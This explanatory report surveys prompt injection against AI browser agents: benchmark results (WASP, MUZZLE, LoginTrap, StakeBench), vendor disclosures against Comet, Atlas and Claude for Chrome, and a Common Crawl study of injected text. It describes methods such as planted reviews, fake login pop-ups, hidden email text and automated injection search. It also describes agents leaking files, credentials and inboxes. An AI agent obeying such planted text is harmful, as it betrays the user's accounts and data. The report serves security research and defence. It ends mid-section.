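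Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to that directory and let it overwrite the records. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file.

He considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because other sensitive files also needed protection and some people had good reasons to write to that directory. He recommended capabilities instead. A capability both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, a customer would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

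A web agent is in a similar position. The reviewer cannot log in to the customer's account, but the agent is already logged in and reads the reviewer's text. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, call agentic browsers a textbook case of this problem. Capabilities are harder to use in an agent than in Tymshare's compiler, where programmers could identify which file name came from the customer and attach the customer's authority to that request. An agent's model turns the whole prompt into one action, and nothing in the action shows whose words prompted it.

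David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to restrict the models' actions with ordinary code. A filter that looks for suspicious sentences may miss attacks and block legitimate requests. Hardy had the same reasons for not checking file names.

### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Web developers have dealt with two similar attacks for decades. The first, SQL injection, exploits the way websites build commands in SQL, a database language. A shop might look up a customer by inserting a surname between single quotation marks in an SQL command. If the surname is O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and parses the remaining letters as part of the command. Attackers can use this to extract or change the shop's data. In the second attack, cross-site scripting, a customer's text contains markup that the browser runs as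 code.

Both attacks have effective remedies. With a parameterised query, the shop sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database never reads any part of the name as a command. The shop can prevent cross-site scripting by sanitising the review, which removes dangerous markup, or by escaping it, which replaces special characters. The browser displays an escaped angle bracket as a bracket instead of treating it as the start of a tag.

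These remedies work because databases and browsers use parsers, programs that read text according to an exact grammar, so a developer can identify every character with a special meaning and handle it. In English, no character turns a sentence into a command, and the same words can be a request in one place and a quotation in another. Removing everything that could work as an instruction would therefore remove most of the language. Villa and colleagues call the attack on agents "cross-site prompting" because it resembles cross-site scripting, but they conclude that the old defences do not transfer.

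Escaping doesn't reliably protect the structure of a snapshot. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that models may interpret escaped punctuation as a boundary between two pieces of data, although a parser would read it as ordinary text.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of the instruction files that users can add to agents, argues that injection into conventional software exploits a parser's failure to separate code from data, whereas these files have no such separation. Web agents differ slightly because role markers do define a separation, but nothing forces the model to follow it. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He bases this on how current models work, so it might not hold for a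 different kind of model.

### Hidden, third-party and untrusted content

Dangerous text on a page can be visible, like the review on the headphone page, or hidden. Irshad and colleagues list alt text, ARIA labels, placeholders and off-screen elements among the places where an attacker might put it. The shop's developer may also have given the review section an invisible ARIA label, such as "Customer Reviews". If the harness deleted everything invisible, it would keep the reviewer's sentence and lose the developer's label. The defence that Villa and colleagues built relies on such labels and on class names to work out where untrusted content begins. Some invisible text has more than one author, such as alt text that a developer's template fills with a customer's chosen name.

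Text written by a third party also doesn't always have a third-party origin. The review and a discount notice that an outside company's script writes into the page both have the shop's origin, though the shop wrote neither. A payment form may have a different origin from the shop, but the agent has to use it to complete the purchase. Blocking all foreign origins would then stop the payment but still let the review through. Iqbal raises a similar case, a booking widget from another company that the user's task requires. He concludes that software can't settle such cases from the page alone, so his system asks the user.

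### Instruction injection and data injection

In an instruction injection, the attacker's text tells the agent to do something the user did not ask for, like the sentence about the delivery address. In a data injection, the attacker supplies false information and the agent carries out the user's own task wrongly. Choi and colleagues study data injections in which the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data. They write the model's input as instructions *I*, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. On the headphone page, the element numbers and roles that the harness writes are trusted data, and the review is untrusted. The attacker can add text $D_A$ only to the untrusted part, which they write as $D_U \Vert D_A$. In a successful instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the text had been among its instructions:

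$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In a successful data injection, it behaves almost as if the text had been among the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

If part of a review looks like the harness's entry for a button, the model may mistake it for the Buy button and click on something else. It is still following the user's request to buy the headphones. Choi and colleagues used a fake page element in this way to make three web agents click where an attacker wanted. A defence that only separates instructions from data does not address this, because the model never treats the text as an instruction. When Choi and colleagues tested recent defences, instruction injections almost never succeeded, but data injections succeeded in up to half of attempts.

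Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether a fake button with no instruction counts. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party misleading the model with malicious instructions, which would exclude such a button. Piet and colleagues classify attacks by their effect. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent take new actions outside the task. In outcome manipulation, the task stays the same but ends differently. An attack that uses an instruction can still be outcome manipulation, as when a seller plants text telling the agent to buy a cheap copy of the headphones.

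### Injected commands and dishonest reviews

Piet and colleagues count only some fake reviews as attacks on a web agent. If a user wants the best headphones under $200, a review that instructs the model to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair is an attack, but a batch of false praise for the second-best pair under $200 is not, because it could mislead a human shopper too. Villa and colleagues also exclude fake reviews, which they leave to the platform's moderators.

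*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives its monitoring model a working definition of an injection as text that is not ordinary content of its type and that addresses the agent with instructions. By this definition, "Don't buy these, get the older model" is an ordinary review despite its commanding tone, since reviewers often write this way to other customers. A false statement that the manufacturer has recalled the headphones is harder to classify. It contains no instructions and doesn't mention AI, but its author may have written it to send agents to another seller.

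OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. This makes the boundary between commands and lies less useful in practice. Researchers need it to decide what to count, but the user receives the wrong headphones whichever one the reviewer used.

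### Page instructions the agent should follow

An agent has to follow some instructions on a page to use the web. For example, a shop's checkout form may include an instruction to enter a postcode, and the agent should follow it because the shop needs the postcode for delivery. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor for prompt injections with a rule that harmless instructions do not count as injections if they are necessary for the user's task.

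Another of its rules also treats content from a source the user named as harmless. If the task is to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email are acceptable. This works for a user who trusts Alice, but it works less well for the shop. A user who asks for a summary of the reviews has named a source too, but has not agreed to let the reviewers change the delivery address.

Attackers can also make their instructions look necessary to the user's task. Shapira and colleagues wrote injections that resembled helpful guidance, such as a note that the current version of the site is out of date, and the agents they tested often followed these injections. On the headphone page, a request to confirm the delivery address before payment could be a normal checkout step or part of a seller's product description. The wording may be identical in both, so the agent would need to know who wrote the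 request, and most snapshots do not include that information.

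## What controlled tests have measured

Researchers measure how often injected text redirects an agent by testing it on copies of websites, where a successful attack harms no real account. They give the agent an ordinary task, plant text on a page it will visit, and record what it does.

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built *WASP*, one of the best-known of these tests, because they were dissatisfied with earlier ones. They point out that many had let the attacker control the whole page, but someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without tricking an agent. In others, the attacker's goal was harmless, such as making the agent print a certain phrase.

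### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP runs on working copies of the forum Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss software. The attacker can do only what any member can do, which is write posts and comments or open an issue (a problem report attached to a software project). The attacker's 21 goals include deleting the user's project, giving a stranger access to it and changing the email address on the user's account. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two easy user tasks, such as replying to a post, and two ways of writing the injection, which gave 84 cases. In the main results, the attacker knows what the user asked for.

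The researchers scored every case in two ways. GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the injection had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checked the site itself, for instance whether the project still existed. The table shows results from runs in which the system prompt did not warn about injections.

| Model | Snapshot | Started the attack | Finished it | Completed the user's task |
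|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Accessibility tree | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and annotated screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | Accessibility tree as tool output | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

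OpenAI's o1 started 72 attacks and finished 14, while GPT-4o with the accessibility tree alone started 27 and finished one. The high figure for o1 is surprising because OpenAI had trained it to rank tool output below the user's request, and the harness supplied page text only as tool output.

Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand to see why so few attacks succeeded. In nearly half of the cases they examined, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, but often it clicked on unrelated elements, even when its reasoning showed that it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle for attackers was the agents' lack of skill, which they call "security by incompetence" in the conference version of the paper.

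The agents' results on ordinary tasks support this explanation. On a standard set of injection-free tasks for the same two kinds of site, o1 completed 21%, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree 19%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%. Most of the attacker's goals took several steps, so agents this weak would probably have failed at many of them even if the user had requested them. The agents did much better on WASP's user tasks because the researchers had chosen easy ones.

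If users are protected by agents' incompetence, that protection should disappear as agents improve. The o1 results already suggested this, since o1 finished about a fifth of the attacks it started. It ran in a different harness from GPT-4o, with a short history of earlier pages, but the harness alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini started 45 attacks in o1's harness and finished none.

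### Automated search for weak points

WASP used fixed injections written by hand, whereas a real attacker could revise one that failed. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this trial and error with a group of language models. It first records the agent carrying out the user's task to find out which parts of the pages the agent reads. It then ranks the places where an ordinary user could add text, writes an injection to suit the best one and runs the agent again. If the attack fails, it changes the wording or moves to the next place.

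During this search, the attacker must see the messages between the agent and its model, which anyone running their own copy of the agent can do. The finished attack requires only an ordinary user account, unless the attacker also hosts a fake page.

The researchers tested two agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, on copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-advertisements site and a database tool. Both agents combine the DOM with screenshots. The researchers ran the search five times for each attacker goal. A run was partly successful if the agent adopted the attacker's goal, and fully successful if the agent also achieved it. A model judged the outcomes, and a person checked the full successes.

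With GPT-4o in Browser Use, the agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs (78%) and achieved it in 18 (33%). The success rate varied a good deal between goals. The agent entered the user's name and password on a fake verification page in four of five runs, but it failed in all five attempts to set up a webhook that would have sent the project's activity to the attacker. Syros and colleagues attribute these failures to the long form the agent had to fill in. Five failures are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 50%.

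Two of the goals involved more than one site. In two of five runs, an agent browsing classified advertisements went to the database tool, logged in with stored credentials and deleted a table of orders. An agent managing software issues deleted the user's forum account in one of five runs. The same-origin policy does not prevent such attacks, because the agent visits the second site and logs in, as the user might.

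The position of the text also mattered. On all three sites where MUZZLE planted text, replies and comments worked best. New forum posts were mostly ineffective because other posts soon pushed them down the page, where the agent never saw them.

Syros and colleagues also tried WASP's fixed injection on three of their own sites, ten times each. It succeeded in 20% of runs, compared with 86.7% for MUZZLE's injections. This comparison favours MUZZLE, since the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. Even so, it shows that an agent's record against a fixed text is a poor guide to how it would do against an attacker who keeps trying. The paper's count of 44 distinct attacks equals the number of fully successful runs in the results, so several successes with the same goal count separately.

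### Fake login pages

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controls the whole page but doesn't know the model, the type of agent or, unlike MUZZLE's attacker, the user's task. The researchers copied 80 real webpages, including pages from travel, shopping and information sites, and took 1,175 matching user tasks from Mind2Web. Each copy had a pop-up that presented logging in as necessary to continue. The pop-up had a close button and a button that led to a fake login form. The researchers gave the agents made-up personal data that they could enter in the form.

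In tests with four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2), the Browser Use agent on average clicked the login button in 93% of tasks and entered personal data in 86%. Different agents running on GPT-4o entered personal data in between 68% and 89% of tasks.

The gap between how often agents start the attack and how often they finish it is small compared with WASP, but the attack is also much shorter. The agent only has to click a button and fill in a form, and the researchers limited every run to five steps. The 86% also applies only to agents already on the fake page, and a real attacker would first have to bring them there. The reviewer in the headphone shop could not use this method on the shop's own page, because they can only post a review, not add a pop-up.

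### Open-ended tasks and shopping

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira and colleagues built a travel site about European cities and posted malicious comments on it, some as text and some as images. They then gave ordinary tasks, such as summarising the page, to four agents: OpenAI's Operator (which works from screenshots), OpenOperator (which combines screenshots with the DOM), Browser Use, and an extension called Do Browser. They report success rates of 80–100% across nine kinds of attack.

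These attacks differed in severity. In one demonstration, Do Browser joined the attacker's video meeting with the user's camera on, and in another, Browser Use sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker. But the researchers also counted an attack as successful if Operator left for a news site or summarised the wrong city. Success rates of 80–100% therefore don't mean that the most damaging attacks worked on every agent.

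Shapira and colleagues think their injections, which resemble helpful guidance, work especially well with open-ended requests, because the agent then plans its own steps. Operator posted an embarrassing comment after the user asked for a summary and told it to handle everything "end-to-end". When the user left out that instruction, it was much harder to get Operator to post anything without asking first.

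The test closest to the headphone purchase is StakeBench, built on WebArena's online shop (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Price?*). The attacker can write reviews, influence their ratings and edit seller information. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agents, Browser Use and NanoBrowser, using attacks they had developed on other models. Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. An attack counted as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal through actions on the site.

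Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the attack disrupted the user's own task. Attacks on the user, such as unwanted purchases and leaks of personal data, succeeded in roughly half of the runs and mostly left the task intact. In the headphone shop, the buyer might receive a normal order confirmation, so checking whether the agent finished the purchase would not reveal the attack. The buyer might notice the changed address only when the parcel failed to arrive.

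Attacks on sellers, which included distorted ratings and malicious cancellations, were the most likely to succeed. Some of these attacks do the buyer little harm. For example, a review that steers the agent towards one pair of headphones may still leave the buyer with an acceptable pair, while the other sellers lose a sale.

### Do better models finish more attacks?

MUZZLE's forum tests provide the most direct evidence since WASP. Syros and colleagues ran the same agent with three models, 15 times each.

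| Model | Adopted the attacker's goal | Achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9 | 9 |

GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, finished every attack it started, which fits the prediction from WASP. GPT-4o finished fewer. Syros and colleagues report that it often abandoned the attack partway through and returned to the user's task, especially when the next step was irreversible, such as deleting an account, so lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main reason. An agent may therefore leave an attack unfinished because it lacks the skill or because it reconsiders, and greater skill need not stop it from reconsidering.

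The agent's design also affects the gap between adopting the attacker's goal and achieving it. On the code-hosting site, Browser Use with GPT-4o adopted the goal in 11 runs and achieved it in three, whereas Agent-E with the same model adopted it in nine and achieved it in seven. Agent-E has a planner and a separate component that operates the browser. The browser component reports only whether a step succeeded, so the planner can't detect that this component has started pursuing the attacker's goal.

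In LoginTrap, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 went from the login button to a completed form most consistently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task. Guo and colleagues suggest that models that are better at completing tasks may also be better at completing attacks once they have accepted the login as part of the task. In StakeBench, however, the effect of the model depended on which agent it was in, so the results do not support a simple ranking of models.

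These results suggest that agents' incompetence no longer offers much protection. In all of the later tests, agents completed a substantial share of attacks, including some that took many steps. But the later tests used different attacks and sites, and none repeated WASP's 84 cases with newer models, so it is less certain how much of the change since WASP is due to better models.

Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, and researchers are still finding new problems with agents. According to *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026), injected page text can lead browser agents to authorise access that the user's task never mentioned.

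### Why the rates cannot be compared

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these tests by their attack success rates and conclude that fake logins are five times as dangerous as forum posts.

| Test | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, Evtimov and colleagues | Own posts, issues and comments | The site's final state matches the attacker's goal | 0–17% |
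| MUZZLE, Syros and colleagues | Text that ordinary users can post, and in some attacks a fake page | The agent adopts and achieves the attacker's goal | 33% with GPT-4o in Browser Use |
| LoginTrap, Guo and colleagues | The whole page and the login form | The agent enters personal data | 86% on average |
| Mind the Web, Shapira and colleagues | Comments and images | Depends on the attack, from a wrong summary to a stolen file | 80–100% |
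| StakeBench, Wang and colleagues | Reviews, ratings and seller information | The agent's actions achieve the attacker's goal | 42–69% |

To see how much the definition of success matters, suppose a researcher has an agent buy the headphones ten times, always with the same review on the page, and gets these results:

| Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Ignored the reviewer's sentence and bought the headphones |
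| 3 | Opened the account settings, then returned to the checkout without changing anything |
| 2 | Typed in the new address but failed to save it |
| 2 | Saved the new address |

The success rate is 70% if an attack counts once the agent starts to follow it, and 20% if it counts only once the shop has stored the new address.

#### Number of attempts

A researcher could also count the pages on which at least one attempt succeeded. There is only one page in this example, so the rate would be 100%. Guo and colleagues report a figure of this kind in addition to their other rates. They allowed nine attempts per page, consisting of three tasks repeated three times each, and with Browser Use at least one attempt succeeded on every page. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

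$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At a success rate of 20%, nine attempts have about an 87% chance of at least one success. This is an approximation because real attempts on the same page are not fully independent. A low success rate per attempt may still be enough for an attacker who plants a review, since many customers' agents may read it and the attacker doesn't need all of them to follow the instructions in it.

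A single MUZZLE run can contain several attempts, because the program revises its attack after a failure. MUZZLE's 33% is therefore the success rate for whole runs. WASP used each injection as written, so its figures show how often a fixed text succeeded.

#### The attacker's knowledge and the position of the text

In WASP's main results, the attacker knows the user's task and can present an injection as part of it. MUZZLE's attacker has also seen how the agent reasons about the task. LoginTrap's attacker knows neither the task nor the agent's reasoning, but has far more control over the page. These advantages are too different for a simple correction to account for them.

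An injection also can't work if the agent doesn't read it. WASP sends the agent straight to the page with the injected text, but the agent may not read that text closely. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can complete one of WASP's tasks, posting a set reply to an issue, without reading the issue's description. The researchers replaced that task with one in which the correct reply depended on the description. In the headphone shop, an agent that only has to click Buy may pay less attention to the reviews than one that has to summarise them.

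#### The harness

Small changes to the harness can also have large effects on how often a model starts an attack. Evtimov and colleagues found that o1 started 85.7% of attacks when its standing instructions were in the "system" role and 58.3% when they were in the "developer" role, though it finished almost the same number (14 and 13). Adding a warning about page instructions to GPT-4o's system prompt roughly halved the share it started, from 32.1% to 16.7%. Each rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a company that uses the same model in its own browser may get quite different results. Tests of filters, such as *WAInjectBench* (2025), instead measure whether a detector recognises an injection.

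#### The agent's ability

Researchers can check whether a low attack success rate is due to the agent's incompetence by giving it the attacker's goal as an ordinary task. MUZZLE includes such a step, but uses it to teach the attacking program how to reach the goal. Suppose the headphone agent saves a new address in only three of ten runs when its own user asks for the change. The reviewer's two successes in ten would then be close to the most any injection could achieve with this agent, and the 20% would mainly reflect the agent's trouble with the address form.

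## What has happened in deployed browsers and on live websites

Tests on copied websites do not show whether the products people use are vulnerable or whether anyone is trying to attack them. Security researchers have therefore attacked commercial browsers, using accounts they set up themselves, and searched the public web for text addressed to AI systems. A successful attack shows that the product was vulnerable at the time. Text on a website shows that somebody wanted to influence AI systems, but not that any agent followed it.

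### The first demonstrations

Researchers began publishing attacks soon after the first AI browsers came out. In August 2025, Brave, a rival browser company, published a report on its blog about indirect prompt injection in Perplexity's Comet (cited in Roesner and Kohlbrenner, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026).

OpenAI released an AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for Apple computers in October 2025. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that several social media users had posted successful injections. One had built a page that could make the agent replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link, which the user might later paste without looking. Atlas already had a logged-out mode, as well as a "Watch Mode" that was meant to keep users attentive while the agent worked on sensitive sites.

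### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven products to see whether an agent would carry information across the boundary that the same-origin policy enforces for scripts. They built test sites on two domains, embedded frames from one in pages from the other, and gave each agent simple requests, such as summarising the page. They tested Atlas with and without its agent mode, in which it can act on pages.

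| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Reads masked passwords | Types text when the user asks | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | If logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
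| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The last column comes from a mild test in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions on the page. Claude, Gemini and Comet refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were not trying to write sophisticated injections, so these refusals are weak evidence that the three would withstand a determined attacker.

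Researchers carried out a complete theft on Atlas in agent mode. The user asked for a summary of a page. The agent read content from another origin, included it in the summary and typed the summary into a form that sent it to the attacker's site. The attack worked whether the outer page or the frame inside it was malicious. A malicious frame is the greater worry, because the pages around frames often contain secrets, while frames from other companies rarely do nowadays. If the headphone shop displayed an advertisement in a frame, the advertiser might obtain the customer's card digits or anything typed into the checkout form.

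Claude, Gemini and Comet had the abilities the theft required, so their resistance to injected text was the only barrier to it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, for these products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

In the tests, Atlas in agent mode and Claude could report what a frame from another origin displayed, but not the text that a user would have to scroll to see. The researchers infer that both agents were reading these frames from screenshots.

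Copilot in Edge could not read frames, but it freely read other open tabs, including those from other origins. Firefox's agent received only the outer page's text, and only after the user clicked a button to request a summary. It was the least risky and least useful of the seven products.

#### Memory

Several agents also mixed information from different sites in their chat history, which an attacker could exploit without injecting any instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test pages contained statements about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. When they later asked Comet about Alice, it combined the answers from pages they had visited earlier. They suggest that a phishing page could plant a false telephone number for a bank in the same way. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent during the visit but still give the user the number weeks later, when it no longer has a record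 of its source.

#### The companies' replies

Brave, Google and Microsoft replied constructively to the researchers' report. OpenAI declined it because it lacked an end-to-end injection, although the published paper describes the theft on Atlas as a full proof of concept. Perplexity also declined it, according to a later University of Washington announcement. Anthropic did not respond. Microsoft, which makes one of the more restricted browsers in the comparison, partly funded the research through gifts.

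In the paper, the researchers recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution instead, particularly with Claude for Chrome, because it can run its own scripts inside any page.

### Zenity's attacks on Comet

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed two attacks on Comet in March 2026. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the first, in which the user asked Comet to accept a calendar invitation. The invitation looked normal at the top, but its description also contained text for the agent. Comet went to the attacker's website, searched the user's computer for a file of passwords (Zenity had put a dummy one there) and sent the contents to the attacker. In one version, Comet displayed a warning after sending the data, and in another it gave no warning.

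Part of the planted text imitated the way Comet's harness would have presented a button to the model. The attack therefore combined an instruction injection with a fake page element like those Choi and colleagues had used.

The second attack began in a similar way and reached the user's password manager, 1Password. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that an attacker could steal individual passwords or take over the whole account without exploiting a flaw in 1Password, because the user had already given the agent access to it. According to Zenity, 1Password's maker confirmed that the root cause was in Perplexity's browser.

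Zenity had reported the file theft to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, classified it as critical and changed Comet's code so that the agent could not open addresses on the user's computer. Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the fix worked. The fix doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, and it limits the agent relatively little, since most tasks on the web don't require reading local files.

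Zenity developed the invitation by sending successive versions between its own accounts until it worked reliably with many different requests. The published attack is therefore little evidence of how often a first attempt would succeed. But a criminal could test an invitation in the same way and send the victim only the finished version. MUZZLE, described above, automates much the same procedure.

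### Zenity's study of five companies' agents

In August 2026, Zenity presented a larger study at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* reports more than 20 security issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Depending on the product, an attacker could reach local files, password managers or accounts, or make purchases. The issues differ so much in severity that the individual cases are more informative than the total.

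#### ChatGPT Atlas

In one case, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter advertised in a post on X. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a comment planted under the post sent the agent to a malicious page. The agent then opened WhatsApp in the browser, where the user was logged in, and messaged every contact, asking them to sign up for the newsletter too. The attack could have spread to anyone who passed that request to a similar agent.

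In a case similar to the headphone purchase, Atlas put a tablet in the basket of a logged-in Amazon account and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing the purchase itself, but Zenity found another way to have the order placed.

Zenity reported these attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to the browsing features of its newer ChatGPT app. But SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched in August. Zenity rated Atlas's protections the most robust of the products it tested.

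OpenAI closed Atlas as a separate browser on 9 August 2026, a few days after the presentation, though it had announced the closure beforehand. OpenAI now offers browsing through its desktop app and a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. The Atlas findings from Zenity and the University of Washington describe a discontinued product and may or may not apply to its successors.

#### Claude in Chrome

In the attack on Anthropic's extension, the user asked for a summary of the latest emails, one of which contained invisible text from the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker could then copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive with another account. Zenity also took over accounts on Slack and X by requesting a login code or password reset and having the agent read the code from the user's email. A person with access to someone's inbox can often do the same, so giving an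 agent access to email is especially dangerous.

The attack relied on the extension's ability to run scripts, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had singled out. Zenity sent its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative". SecurityWeek listed these findings as unpatched too.

#### Flaws and design choices

Zenity reports that some companies fixed the problems quickly, while others considered the behaviour intended. In *PleaseFix*, a summary of a conference talk, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) attributes a weakness to each product: Atlas acts across origins, Gemini and Edge can connect to programs on the user's own computer, Comet opens local files, and Claude runs scripts on any site. He calls these "design choices, not vulnerabilities".

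This helps to explain why the responses differed. Perplexity could block access to local files and still have a working browser agent, but OpenAI could not have stopped Atlas from reading a post on one site and acting on another without removing much of what people used it for.

### LayerX's test of six products

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how LayerX, another security company, tested Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's extension and three smaller products, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A malicious page gave each agent a puzzle to work through, then directed it to the user's work repository on GitHub. All six agents copied login credentials from the repository and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as a violation of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had made for the test, but the page could have sent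 the agents to any site where the user was logged in.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, and Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX says the patch failed. The three smaller companies did not respond.

### The companies behind the demonstrations

Zenity and LayerX sell protection against attacks like these, and Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the same week as its Black Hat presentation. Such companies have an incentive to publish their most alarming results and little reason to mention failed attempts. None of their demonstrations includes an attack success rate that readers could compare with those from controlled tests.

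There are still good reasons to believe the attacks worked. Perplexity reproduced the file theft, and the university researchers, who had no such product to sell, independently found that four of the same agents could move information between origins. The demonstrations show that an attacker with time to prepare could have caused serious harm with these products.

These demonstrations do not establish that anyone was harmed, although some summaries are unclear about this. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the WhatsApp messages as a form of harm to users but also calls the attack a proof of concept. Counting such entries as attacks on real victims will overstate how often agents have been attacked.

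### Injected text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports the largest search for injected text on live websites. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, drawn from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages.

A search of this archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, grouping similar ones. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

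The researchers found another 3,312 injections with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These bring the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, but they don't help estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched for them directly.

The true number is probably higher, for two reasons. A search for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording, and OpenAI has reported that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which doesn't need those phrases. Common Crawl also contains only public pages, so the search misses injections in private content, such as the email and calendar invitation that Zenity used for some of its attacks.

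#### Who wrote it

The reviewer in the headphone shop turns out to be an unusual kind of author. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl injections by who had put them there:

| Author | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| People supplying content such as job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users writing comments or posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

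An operator can add the same text to thousands of pages with one change, which inflates the page count in the first row. Comments and posts make up a much larger share when counted by host, with 81 hosts compared with 179 for operators.

About 45% of the Common Crawl injections would not reach an agent that reads only the DOM. Operators delivered these 5,408 injections in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but which are not part of the DOM. In the full collection, about 70% of injections were in headers, comments, metadata or other parts that the browser does not display. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would also miss the comments.

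#### What it was for

Much of the injected text was defensive. In the full collection, roughly 4,000 injections were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify bots. About 1,500 tried to manipulate reputations, for example by having an AI system treat one page as the only reliable source on its subject. The most common wording, found on 373 hosts, was only a request for random numbers. Most authors seem to have copied their text, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

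Text addressed to AI systems can be helpful. The security company Palo Alto Networks begins one of its articles about prompt injection with a note asking AI agents not to follow the examples the article quotes.

#### Whether it worked

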